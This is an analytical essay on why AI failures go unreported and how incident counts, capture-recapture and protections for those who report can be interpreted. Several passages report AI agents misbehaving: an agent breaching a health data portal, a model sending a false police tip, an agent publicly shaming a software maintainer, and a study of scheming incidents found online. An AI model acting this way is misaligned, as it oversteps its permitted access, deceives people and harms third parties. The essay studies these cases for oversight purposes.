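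These reporting duties often don't cover misuse either. The EU Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not have required Microsoft to report how an Israeli intelligence unit used its services. The duties also mostly begin after something has gone wrong, so an employee's warning that a company isn't monitoring its models properly usually wouldn't trigger them.

The deadlines for reporting an incident start when the company learns of it or establishes that its system probably caused it. The duty to report may give managers a reason not to investigate too closely, because they don't have to report incidents they don't know about. *Null Compliance* raises the same concern about employers that avoid auditing their hiring tools.

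California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents directly to its Office of Emergency Services. An annotator or a business client could use that route without the developer's help, but only for the same narrow set of incidents. The office keeps individual reports confidential, and from 2027 it must publish yearly summaries that don't identify anyone. A report that reaches the state may therefore never become a public record that researchers can examine.

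### How long disclosure took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long a failure can go unnoticed or stay known only to a company. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

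In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so the police had little reason to trace its source. Anthropic described the case publicly on 9 October, in a review of unintended actions during its evaluations and internal use. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

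A company may need weeks to find an incident in its logs, work out what happened and decide whom to tell. Dates alone can't separate slow detection from reluctance to disclose, so neither delay is evidence that frightened employees kept quiet. But once staff have found an incident, they may be the only people who know about it until the company discloses it. Confidentiality terms apply to them throughout that period, so the longer a company waits, the more the public depends on someone willing to break those terms.

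The company usually also controls what outsiders can check. For example, METR could examine the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had asked it to.

The new American laws probably would not have made these disclosures faster either. An intrusion with minor effects and a tip that went to spam injured nobody, so California's law would probably require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI had nevertheless published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Companies that disclose more than the law requires can choose which cases to include and when to publish them.

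### Databases built from the news

The two best-known incident databases rely mainly on news, so they can record incidents that a company hasn't disclosed. An injured customer, a court filing or a bystander's video can lead to an article, and then to a database entry, without help from anyone who depends on the deployer.

The databases therefore reflect what journalists choose to cover. A chatbot that insults a celebrity makes a better story than a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants, none of whom knows why. Failures at famous companies attract more coverage than the same failures at a payroll supplier. The first lawyers to file citations invented by ChatGPT made headlines around the world, but reporters have less reason to cover the five-hundredth case because it is no longer new. If coverage falls as a result, a database will show fewer such incidents even if they are becoming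 more common.

Compiling an incident database from news reports doesn't remove the effect of dependence, because journalists need sources too, and those sources may depend on the deployer. Suppose there are 1,000 failures in a year. Of these, 900 are seen only by staff and contractors, and 1% of those reach the press. Members of the public see the other 100, and 20% of those reach the press. The database will then hold nine failures that only insiders saw and 20 that the public saw. The insider-only failures will make up 31% of its entries, although they were 90% of all failures.

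A researcher who treated that database as a fair sample would conclude that most AI failures happen in public. The entry on Meta's glasses is an exception, and it exists because workers in Nairobi talked to reporters from two Swedish newspapers.

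## What the number of reports can and cannot show

A count of reports can also mislead people about whether a system is getting safer. The number of reports that a channel records in a year depends on three other numbers:

recorded reports = exposure × failure rate × capture rate

*Exposure* is how much people use the system, and the failure rate is how often it fails per use. Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times in a year, it fails once in every 10,000 uses, and the channel captures 10% of the failures. There are then 1,000 failures and 100 reports. If the failure rate doubles the next year and the capture rate halves, there are 2,000 failures but still 100 reports, so someone who saw only the reports would think nothing had changed.

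Reports can also rise while a system gets safer. American rules require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but they estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated, but the rate still fell unless the true mileage was below about 108 million.

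### How losses multiply

The capture rate is the product of the pass rates at each stage between a failure and its record. This table uses invented rates and starts with 1,000 failures.

| Stage | Share that passes | Failures left | Failures left if willingness halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| That person recognises it as the AI's | 0.5 | 250 | 250 |
| That person is willing to report it | 0.2 | 50 | 25 |
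| The channel records the report | 0.5 | 25 | About 12 |

Halving any one of the rates, including people's willingness to report, halves the number of records. A fall from 25 records to 12 could therefore mean that staff have become frightened or that the reporting form has stopped working on half of their phones.

Even if everyone in this example became willing to report, the channel would record only 125 of the 1,000 failures, because the other stages would still lose the rest. Fear could also affect more than one stage. If frightened staff stopped looking for problems, noticed half as many, and reported half as many of those, only about six records would remain.

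### Checking news counts against compulsory reports

California's reporting rules for self-driving cars allow a rare check on incident counts based on news. Companies that test the cars there must report every collision within ten days and disclose how far their cars have driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

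The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while collision reports reached 22. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to 0.20 at most, which could be due to chance.

The weak correlation is good evidence that a news-based count can miss most of the changes in how often a type of failure happens, even when companies have to disclose that failure to a regulator. It doesn't measure how many reports anyone withheld, because the two sources don't cover quite the same events. The database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas, which human drivers were supervising, and journalists have little reason to write about a scraped bumper.

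### Estimating harm from incomplete evidence

Most AI systems have no equivalent of California's collision reports, so Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use whatever evidence exists. They begin with a *monitoring question*, which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count, and over what period. For example, they ask how many conversations each year involve an American seeking a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

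The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available evidence:

1. **Direct measurement** from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. **Partial sources** that the analyst combines into an estimate.
3. **Expert judgement** of a plausible range.
4. **Abstention**, if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

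Incident databases usually supply only a minimum, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number already on record. The analyst's confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. Comparing the trends then gives one of four results:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
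| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues found no direct measurement for the self-harm question, so they took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that share to American users of all the main chatbots. They estimated from OpenAI's test results that the chatbots responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

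On these assumptions, relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The result counts as "mitigating" because the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, even though there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6% and "escalating" 9.8%, and leave the remaining 31.6% unclassifiable.

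Users' reluctance to report hardly affects this estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on one deployer's data. Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the rates of bad responses that OpenAI found when testing its own models, so the fall in harm per conversation comes directly from those tests. The tests used especially challenging conversations, so the estimate may also overstate how often ordinary ones went wrong.

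Mengesha and colleagues could not reliably estimate how many Americans police wrongfully arrest because of facial recognition errors. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in 2024, but nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police, so Mengesha and colleagues declined to say whether the problem was getting worse. Calling the trend unknown is more useful here than inferring one from two cases, because regulators can then see which data to collect.

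### When willingness to report changes

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a channel captures 5% of failures in both years, an increase from 50 reports to 100 means failures doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. If it captures 20% in both years, failures rose from 250 to 500, which is still a doubling.

That argument fails if the capture rate changes, and a dismissal could change it within days. Suppose a company's AI agents cause 200 failures in one quarter and staff report 30% of them, or 60. The company then dismisses two people who had raised concerns. In the next quarter, use of the agents grows by 10% and failures rise to 220, but staff report only 15%, or 33. An analyst who assumed stable reporting would classify the trend as "mitigating", although the agents failed as often per use as before.

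If New York's reporting rules make AI companies search their logs more carefully in 2027, reports could rise even if the models have become no worse. Reports could fall when a rival service becomes more expensive, because clients who can no longer afford to switch have more to lose by publicly criticising their current supplier.

Public attention also affects the share of incidents that get reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which combines several sources into an index of AI incidents, notes that the AI Incident Database receives more reports when AI attracts more attention. This could make AI look more dangerous as its use grows, until it becomes routine and coverage falls.

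When few victims report, a small change in the share who do can explain a large change in the number of reports. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Complaints to the FBI about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that often uses AI-generated media rose from about 42,000 in 2024 to 62,000 in 2025. If 4.8% of victims had complained in 2024 and 7.1% in 2025, the number of victims would not have risen.

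Analysts can consider how much the capture rate might have changed instead of assuming it stayed the same. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating bounds on the true trend, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. If reports rose from 100 to 130 from one year to the next, and the capture rate was between 25% and 30% in each year, failures rose by between 8% and 56%. If the capture rate was between 20% and 40%, the true change could be anywhere from a 35% fall to a 160% rise, so the reports don't show whether failures rose or fell.

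### Using two lists to estimate what both missed

If two channels record the same kind of event, analysts can use the overlap between them to help estimate how many events neither recorded. Researchers first used this method, *capture-recapture*, to count animals. In the 1890s Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it to estimate the number of plaice in a Danish fjord.

Suppose a company's hotline has recorded 60 failures and a regulator has recorded 40, with 12 on both lists. The hotline captured 12 of the regulator's 40, or 30%. If it also captured 30% of all failures, there must be 200 in total, because 60 is 30% of 200. The general formula is:

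estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

The two lists contain 88 different failures between them, so the estimate implies that 112 are on neither.

In *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022) tested the method on deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 on both lists, so the two lists covered 214 deaths between them. The formula estimates a total of 246, which is 32 more. Two compensation registers contained exactly 32 deaths that were on neither list. The match was probably partly luck, since another pair of lists gave an estimate of 265 and all four registers may have missed some deaths.

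The method assumes that being on one list makes an event neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Fear can break this assumption, because someone who is afraid to use one channel may be afraid to use them all. Suppose there are again 200 failures, but 100 of them were seen only by frightened people, who report nothing. Of the other 100, the hotline records 60 and the regulator 40, with 24 on both lists. The formula now gives 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100, so it misses every failure that only frightened people saw. Adding a third list would not help if those people avoided its channel too.

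The estimate can also be too high. People who have told the hotline may see no need to tell the regulator, which reduces the overlap. If only six failures were on both lists, the formula would give 400.

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to people with insecure or poorly paid jobs. In Sweden, employers report injuries to a national register after the worker tells them, and workers can also report directly to an insurer. The paper estimated that 22.6% of injuries to the most precarious workers in 2013 were in neither the register nor the insurer's records, compared with 15.0% for workers in secure jobs. For injuries that put the worker in hospital, the figures were 7.3% and 2.9%.

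Both groups were more likely to report severe injuries, but precarious workers reported less at every level of severity. This pattern would appear if it took a more serious injury to make dependent workers report, but fear may not be the only cause. Precarious workers often receive less training and may not know how to report. Unreported injuries were also more common among people who earned over twice the median, who presumably had less to fear than most. But workers too frightened to tell their employer may also have avoided the insurer, so the true gap could be larger than the estimate.

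Capture-recapture would be harder to use for AI. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news, so they tend to include the same incidents, and comparing them would probably underestimate the total. Analysts also have to recognise when two reports concern the same event. The Norwegian and Swedish researchers could use personal identification numbers for this, but anonymous reports of AI failures have no equivalent. If analysts missed three of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267. So although anonymity may encourage people to report, it may also make it harder to estimate how many others did not.

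### What reports can still show

One credible report can prove that a type of failure happens, even if nobody knows how often. *Scheming in the wild* calls such cases "proofs of existence". In the case with the highest score for strength of evidence, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Shambaugh described the incident on his blog, and the agent's owner later shared its instructions, which were not designed to cause such behaviour. Similarly, a single clip with a visible face would prove that the software for Meta's glasses had failed, no matter how many annotators kept quiet.

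The severity of reports can be informative too, because a rise in selectivity may mean that people are keeping lesser problems to themselves.

The timing of a change in the number of reports can help identify its cause. Fear usually builds over weeks or months, but a software update can change a system overnight. If complaints about wrong answers triple the day after an update, the update is a more likely cause than a sudden change in users' willingness to complain. A news story on the same day could also explain the increase, but it would probably lead to more complaints about other features too.

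Reading reports can reveal more than counting them. Abraham and colleagues used the places and companies named in the AI Incident Database to identify three turning points for self-driving cars in California: Waymo's arrival in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. However, they had already seen the official collision data, which may have made these events easier to pick out.

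Reports can also show that a system harms one group more than others, as Dai, Gradu and colleagues demonstrate in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025). Suppose older people make up 20% of the applicants that a hiring tool assesses but file 35% of the complaints, which is 1.75 times their share. That could be because they complain more readily, but if analysts are confident that older applicants file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average applicant, then the tool must harm them at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

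Dai and colleagues tried their method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. It would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the settings. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for when they ran the test.

The method is less useful when the group that is harmed most is also the most dependent on the deployer. If an AI system harms contractors twice as often as average, but they file half as many reports per harm, their share of the reports will match their share of the workforce and the method will flag nothing.

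### When more reports are good news

A rise in reports is good news if people are reporting failures they used to hide. Suppose a company's AI systems fail 1,000 times a year, and 40 of the failures are serious. Staff report 60 failures, including 30 of the serious ones. After the company starts to protect people who report, staff report 150 failures, including 36 of the serious ones. The share of reports about serious failures falls from 50% to 24% because most of the extra reports are about minor problems.

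If the systems had instead become 2.5 times as likely to fail, reports would also have risen to 150, but about 75 of them would have been serious. The optimistic explanation is more convincing if failures that nobody can hide, such as service outages, have not increased.

*Scheming in the wild* found that credible incidents of AI systems working against their users' intentions rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that appeared to discuss such behaviour rose only by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so more talk about AI can't easily explain the whole increase. But companies released several new AI agents during those months. The new agents may have behaved worse, more people may have used them, or users may have become better at posting evidence. The study could not separate these explanations.

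### Duplicate, mistaken and strategic reports

The reporting equation assumes that each failure produces at most one report and that every report is true. A fuller version would be:

recorded reports = (exposure × failure rate × capture rate × reports per captured failure) + false reports

Duplicates can greatly inflate a count. *Scheming in the wild* reduced 895 credible posts to 698 incidents by merging posts about the same event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm for 2025 in the OECD's monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The duplicates arise partly because the monitor groups articles over a four-day period, so a later article about the same event can become a new entry.

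But duplicates also indicate how readily people report. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) examines reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York. The first report establishes that a tree has fallen, and the number of further reports before the city deals with it indicates how often people in that area report such problems. If ten trees each lie in the street for ten days after the first report and receive 20 further reports in total, the reporting rate is 0.2 per tree per day. If another area has only five further reports for the same number of trees and days, its rate is 0.05, so a fallen tree there would typically wait four times as long for its first report.

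Liu and colleagues found that people in downtown Manhattan reported problems at about three times the rate of people in Queens, after accounting for the type of problem, and that people reported hazards more readily. The same approach could work for an AI service outage that affects thousands of clients, but not for a fault that only one annotator sees.

Mistaken and invented reports can outnumber true ones even when very few uses lead to a false report. Suppose people use a system a million times and it fails 1,000 times. If they report 5% of the failures, there are 50 true reports. If one in 10,000 of the other uses leads to a false report, there are about 100 false ones, so only about a third of the reports are true.

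*Scheming in the wild* tried to limit this problem by telling the AI model that rated the posts to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Such a strict filter removes many false reports but also discards some true ones. Analysts can instead allow for false reports in their calculations, as Dai and colleagues do. Suppose members of a group file 1.5 times as many reports per person as average. If the members the system has harmed report at twice the average rate and the others report at the average rate, the system must have harmed half of the group, because half at 2 and half at 1 average 1.5.

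Some people also file false or exaggerated reports on purpose, perhaps to damage a competitor's product or to get a refund. None of these studies measured how common this is, but people who don't depend on the deployer have less reason to fear retaliation for it.

False reports can therefore hide the effect of fear. If fear halved the 50 true reports in the example above but left the 100 false ones unchanged, the total would fall by only 17%, from 150 to 125. The share of true reports would fall from a third to a fifth. Managers might then take reports less seriously, which would give honest people even less reason to file them.

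## What makes dependent people more willing to report

Deployers, regulators and lawmakers can change several parts of the decision rule. They can lower r, the chance of retaliation, or raise p, the chance that a report leads to a remedy. They can improve U, the person's outside option, or pay people who report. They can also look for failures without relying on anyone to report them.

| Measure | What it changes | Main evidence |
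|---|---|---|
| Deniable answers | Lowers r | A randomised experiment in garment factories |
| Anonymity | Lowers r if the person is hard to identify | Mixed |
| Independent recipient and limited immunity | Lowers r, including the risk of punishment for one's own mistake | Fifty years of aviation reports, with no comparison group |
| Legal protection | Lowers r | Injury rates in American states |
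| Rewards | Adds a gain from reporting | Fraud cases |
| Pooled reports | Raises p and can lower r | Mostly proposals |
| Easier exit | Raises U | Studies of harassment charges and injuries |
| Audits and log reviews | Removes the need for a report | Reviews of hospital records |

### Answers that prove nothing about one person

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested whether workers report more harassment when nobody can prove what they said. They surveyed 2,245 workers at two factories of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, by phone outside working hours. Interviewers asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

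In the ordinary version of the survey, the interviewer asked these questions directly and also noted the worker's team and supervisor. The researchers randomly assigned other workers to versions that changed one or more of three things:

- **Hard garbling.** Software recorded a fifth of "no" answers as "yes". The interviewer explained this first, so workers knew that a recorded "yes" didn't prove they had complained.
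- **Rapport.** The interviewer first chatted with the worker about family and hobbies.
- **Fewer identifying details.** The interviewer did not ask about the worker's team or supervisor.

Hard garbling had by far the clearest effect. These figures already exclude the "yes" answers that the software added:

| Type of harassment | Reported in the ordinary version | Increase from hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
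| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

Rapport had no clear effect overall. It may have encouraged women to report and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Asking for fewer identifying details may have increased reports of physical harassment, but the evidence was weak. It had no detectable effect on reports of the other two types of harassment.

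The workers had less than seven years of schooling on average, so some may have misunderstood the garbling. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted those workers' answers as "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

The interviewer also assured workers that the system was safe when explaining garbling, and this assurance may also have affected their answers. To check, the researchers asked everyone another sensitive question without garbling, about whether supervisors obstructed requests for leave. Workers who had just heard the assurance were no more likely to answer "yes". This suggests that deniability itself made workers more willing to report, although the researchers had no independent record of harassment to compare with the answers.

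### Recovering the true rate

An analyst can work out how many people really said "yes" without knowing who they were. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question and 75 say "yes". The software changes a fifth of the 925 "no" answers, which is 185, so the records show 260 "yes" answers, or 26%. The correction is:

t = (y − g) ÷ (1 − g)

Here y is the recorded share of "yes" answers, g is the share of "no" answers that the software changes, and t is the share of people who really said "yes". With y = 0.26 and g = 0.2, t is 0.06 ÷ 0.8 = 0.075, or 7.5%. A supervisor who got hold of the records would find 260 of 1,000 people marked "yes", only 29% of whom had complained.

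Changing answers at random makes the estimate less precise. In a survey of 200 people with the same true rate, random variation in how many answers the software changes would typically put the estimate off by about 3.4 percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting exactly two of every ten respondents in advance for an automatic "yes", which would cut the typical error here to about 0.9 points. But this weakens the protection, because if a group of ten has three recorded "yes" answers, at least one must be real.

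An older method leaves the garbling to the person answering, who might roll a die in private, say "yes" on a one or two, and otherwise tell the truth. Frightened people often say "no" whatever they roll, and if everyone does so, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Hard garbling avoids this because software does the garbling, but people have to trust whoever runs the software, and workers may not trust an employer they already fear.

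Garbling, in which software changes some "no" answers to "yes", suits surveys better than detailed incident reports. Software could disguise a real account of a fault only by inventing convincing false ones, which engineers would then waste time investigating. A real account may also contain details that only one person knew, which could identify that person. But surveys provide less detail. A garbled survey can establish that 7.5% of annotators have seen unblurred faces without identifying any clips for engineers to examine.

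A deployer, or better an outside body, could help measure underreporting by using garbling to ask annotators whether they had seen a serious fault and kept quiet about it. Nobody appears to have tried this at an AI company.

### Why leaving out a name may not be enough

Anonymity lowers the risk of retaliation only if the employer can't guess who made the report. If four people tested a model, the employer has four suspects, and a report that describes a particular test may point to one of them. Removing details of the test protects the person but can also remove what an engineer needs to find the fault.

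AI systems make anonymity harder because deployers often keep logs. Someone who reports a dangerous answer will usually quote it, and the deployer can search its logs for those words and find the reporter's account. An outside body could keep the transcript and send the deployer only a description, but the deployer might then be unable to reproduce the fault.

The Bangladeshi workers may have doubted that leaving out their team would protect them. The researchers got their phone numbers from the employer's human resources department, so someone knew whom the interviewer was calling. Garbling could protect even a worker whose name was recorded.

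Anonymous reports are also hard to follow up, because nobody can ask the person what happened next. A *confidential* system avoids this problem because the people who run it know who made the report and keep the name from everyone else.

### Why NASA receives pilots' reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *ASRS*.

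The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in May 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, and it waived some penalties. But pilots and others in aviation were uneasy about sending reports to an agency that could punish them, according to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which did aviation research and had no power to discipline anyone, to take over.

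The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA paid for it and NASA ran it. The FAA had already offered protection to people who reported, so the main change was who received the reports. Reynard, who directed the system, thought NASA's independence was as important as confidentiality, though this was an informed judgement, not a measurement.

The system protects people who report by not keeping their names. The paper form has a strip at the top with the pilot's name and phone number. A NASA analyst can call with questions, then removes the strip, stamps it and posts it back, so the pilot has proof of filing a report and NASA no longer has the pilot's name. Analysts also remove airline names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database.

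Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. *Use immunity* means that the FAA won't use the report as evidence against the person. *Transactional immunity* means that the FAA won't impose a penalty for the mistake even if it finds out some other way. The second kind applies only under conditions that Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, sets out:

- the person broke the rule by accident;
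- the case involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the person was unfit for the job;
- the FAA had not found the person in breach of the rules in the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days of the mistake, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Immunity can make reporting worthwhile even for someone who expects no remedy. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10% chance that the FAA will discover a mistake and suspend the pilot's licence, a loss of 50 units. With immunity, filing a report takes 1 unit of effort and removes an expected loss of 5 units, whereas reporting created a risk in the harassment and annotator examples.

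The waiver has to be limited so that pilots can't escape punishment for recklessness by filling in a form. The FAA narrowed it in 1979 after a dispute. Reynard thinks the original version would eventually have ended the programme, and that a reporting system could manage without transactional immunity (protection from punishment for the reported event) but not without use immunity (protection from having the report used against the person who filed it).

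ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it began (NASA, *ASRS Program Briefing*). It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total (NASA, *CALLBACK*, 2026). The increase isn't all due to the protections, because air traffic has grown and online forms have made reporting easier. The content of the reports is better evidence that people trust the system. Reynard found human error in more than 70% of the first 297,000 reports, and most people were frank about their own mistakes.

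People also have reason to think their reports are useful. NASA replies to everyone who files a report, sends them a newsletter about lessons from other reports, and has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. Reynard warned that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. But NASA cautions that the reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, so even a trusted system can't give the true number of failures.

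### Could AI have a similar system?

Immunity would help most with failures that people hide because they broke a rule themselves. In the earlier example, having to admit using a banned chatbot raised an employee's threshold for reporting from 9 units to 65. A credible promise not to punish such breaches if staff report them promptly could reverse most of that increase.

The FAA can waive penalties because it licenses pilots and imposes the penalties itself, but nobody in AI has that role. An AI user usually fears an employer or a company that can close their account, and an outside body can't grant immunity from either. ECRI, the patient-safety organisation that now collects AI errors, can give health providers an independent place to report, but it can't stop a hospital from disciplining a nurse.

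Companies could run their own reporting schemes, as airlines do alongside ASRS. NASA warns that a company may be tempted to suppress reports that make it look bad, and that other companies can't learn from the reports unless it shares them. United's warning did not reach TWA because United had not shared it.

ASRS is also a poor model for reporting deliberate misuse. Hooey says it is not a whistleblowing system. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to investigators, with the names attached. This poses little risk to a pilot who made an honest mistake, but an employee who reports managers for breaking the law needs a different kind of protection.

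### Do laws against retaliation work?

American employers can generally dismiss workers for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Starting in the 1970s, courts in many states let workers sue employers who fired them for claiming injury compensation and, later, for whistleblowing. Fifteen states had adopted this exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Johnson and colleagues compared injury rates in states that adopted it at different times.

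Injury and illness rates fell by 11% to 13% starting the year after a state adopted the exception. Employers also complied better with safety rules. Laws passed by state legislatures had weaker effects and reduced injuries only when the penalties for employers were strong enough. Workers who sued under the court-made exception could win punitive damages, which can be much larger than lost wages.

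Banning retaliation may change little if employers aren't penalized for it. The federal safety law banned retaliation, but employers that broke the ban faced no fines. In a 1990 government report, fewer than 10% of the federal safety agency's inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear.

The court-made exception reduced injuries more among employers with unions. A union can explain the law to workers and help them use it, so legal protection may do little for an annotator who has never heard of it and can't afford a lawyer.

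These results are stronger evidence about safety than about reporting. The exception also protected compensation claims, which raise an employer's insurance costs, so employers may have made workplaces safer as much to avoid those costs as from fear of whistleblowers. On the other hand, protected workers should be more willing to report their injuries, which would make any improvement look smaller.

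### Whom the current laws protect

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. These are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 protects other employees only when they report a violation. The boundary between the groups is unclear, so an engineer who notices a danger outside their usual work may not know which rules apply.

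Covered employees can report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The law forbids the developer to retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report, which could raise p as well as lower r. Directors must receive a quarterly summary of reports, except those in which they are accused.

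Early drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors, board members and company officers. The final version dropped them, even though contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. SB 53 would therefore not protect an annotator employed by a firm like Sama.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects not only employees but also self-employed contractors, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. If an employer punishes someone who made a protected report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so it may not protect someone who reports a danger that no rule addresses.

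| Who | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at a frontier developer | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law | Breaches of EU law |
| The developer's other employees | Breaches of the law | Breaches of EU law |
| Contractors and their staff | Not protected by SB 53 | Breaches of EU law that they learn about through work |
| Business clients | Not protected by SB 53 | Unclear |
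| Consumers | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected |

Outside testers also lack legal protection unless they work for the developer or under a contract, so most still rely on the voluntary safe harbours that some companies offer.

In the United States, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example of the gap in federal law that the Act would fill. A company's tests reveal that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with weak safeguards and misdescribes the test results. An employee who told the government might have no protection under existing law, because it isn't clear that the company did anything illegal.

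The bill would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security, and of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. Companies could not use contracts to remove these rights. The bill would protect only reports to the government or within the company, so it would not cover an employee who spoke to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. Bullock and Arnold defend this limit, arguing that a broader law could let a disgruntled employee hand trade secrets to a competitor. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

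Lawyers also disagree about what an employee could win under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that covered employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages and that its remedies are ambiguous. If Johnson and colleagues are right that weak penalties achieve little, whether SB 53 changes anyone's behaviour could depend on how courts settle this question.

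### Paying people to report

A reward can offset the risk of retaliation without reducing it. The annotator with no other job to go to had an expected loss of 5 units from reporting, and so reported only if a fix was worth more than 25. A 2% chance of a reward worth 200 units would offset 4 units of that loss. With only 1 unit left, the annotator would report if a fix was worth more than 5.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs the best-known scheme. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Bullock and Arnold count more than $2.2 billion in awards to over 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each.

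The scheme's large payments may have gone to people who would have reported anyway, so a comparison between industries is better evidence that rewards encourage reporting. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Healthcare whistleblowers can often claim a share of money recovered for the government. Healthcare also differs from other industries in ways besides these rewards, but the gap is large.

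Money is rarely the only motive. Beri and Baker found signs of a financial motive in 27% of their 30 cases and a moral one in at least 87%, though few of those whistleblowers could have claimed a reward. In a study they cite, pharmaceutical whistleblowers stood to receive 15% to 25% of any money recovered, but their top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, though people have reason to describe their motives generously. A reward may also help someone act on a moral concern by making it financially possible to report.

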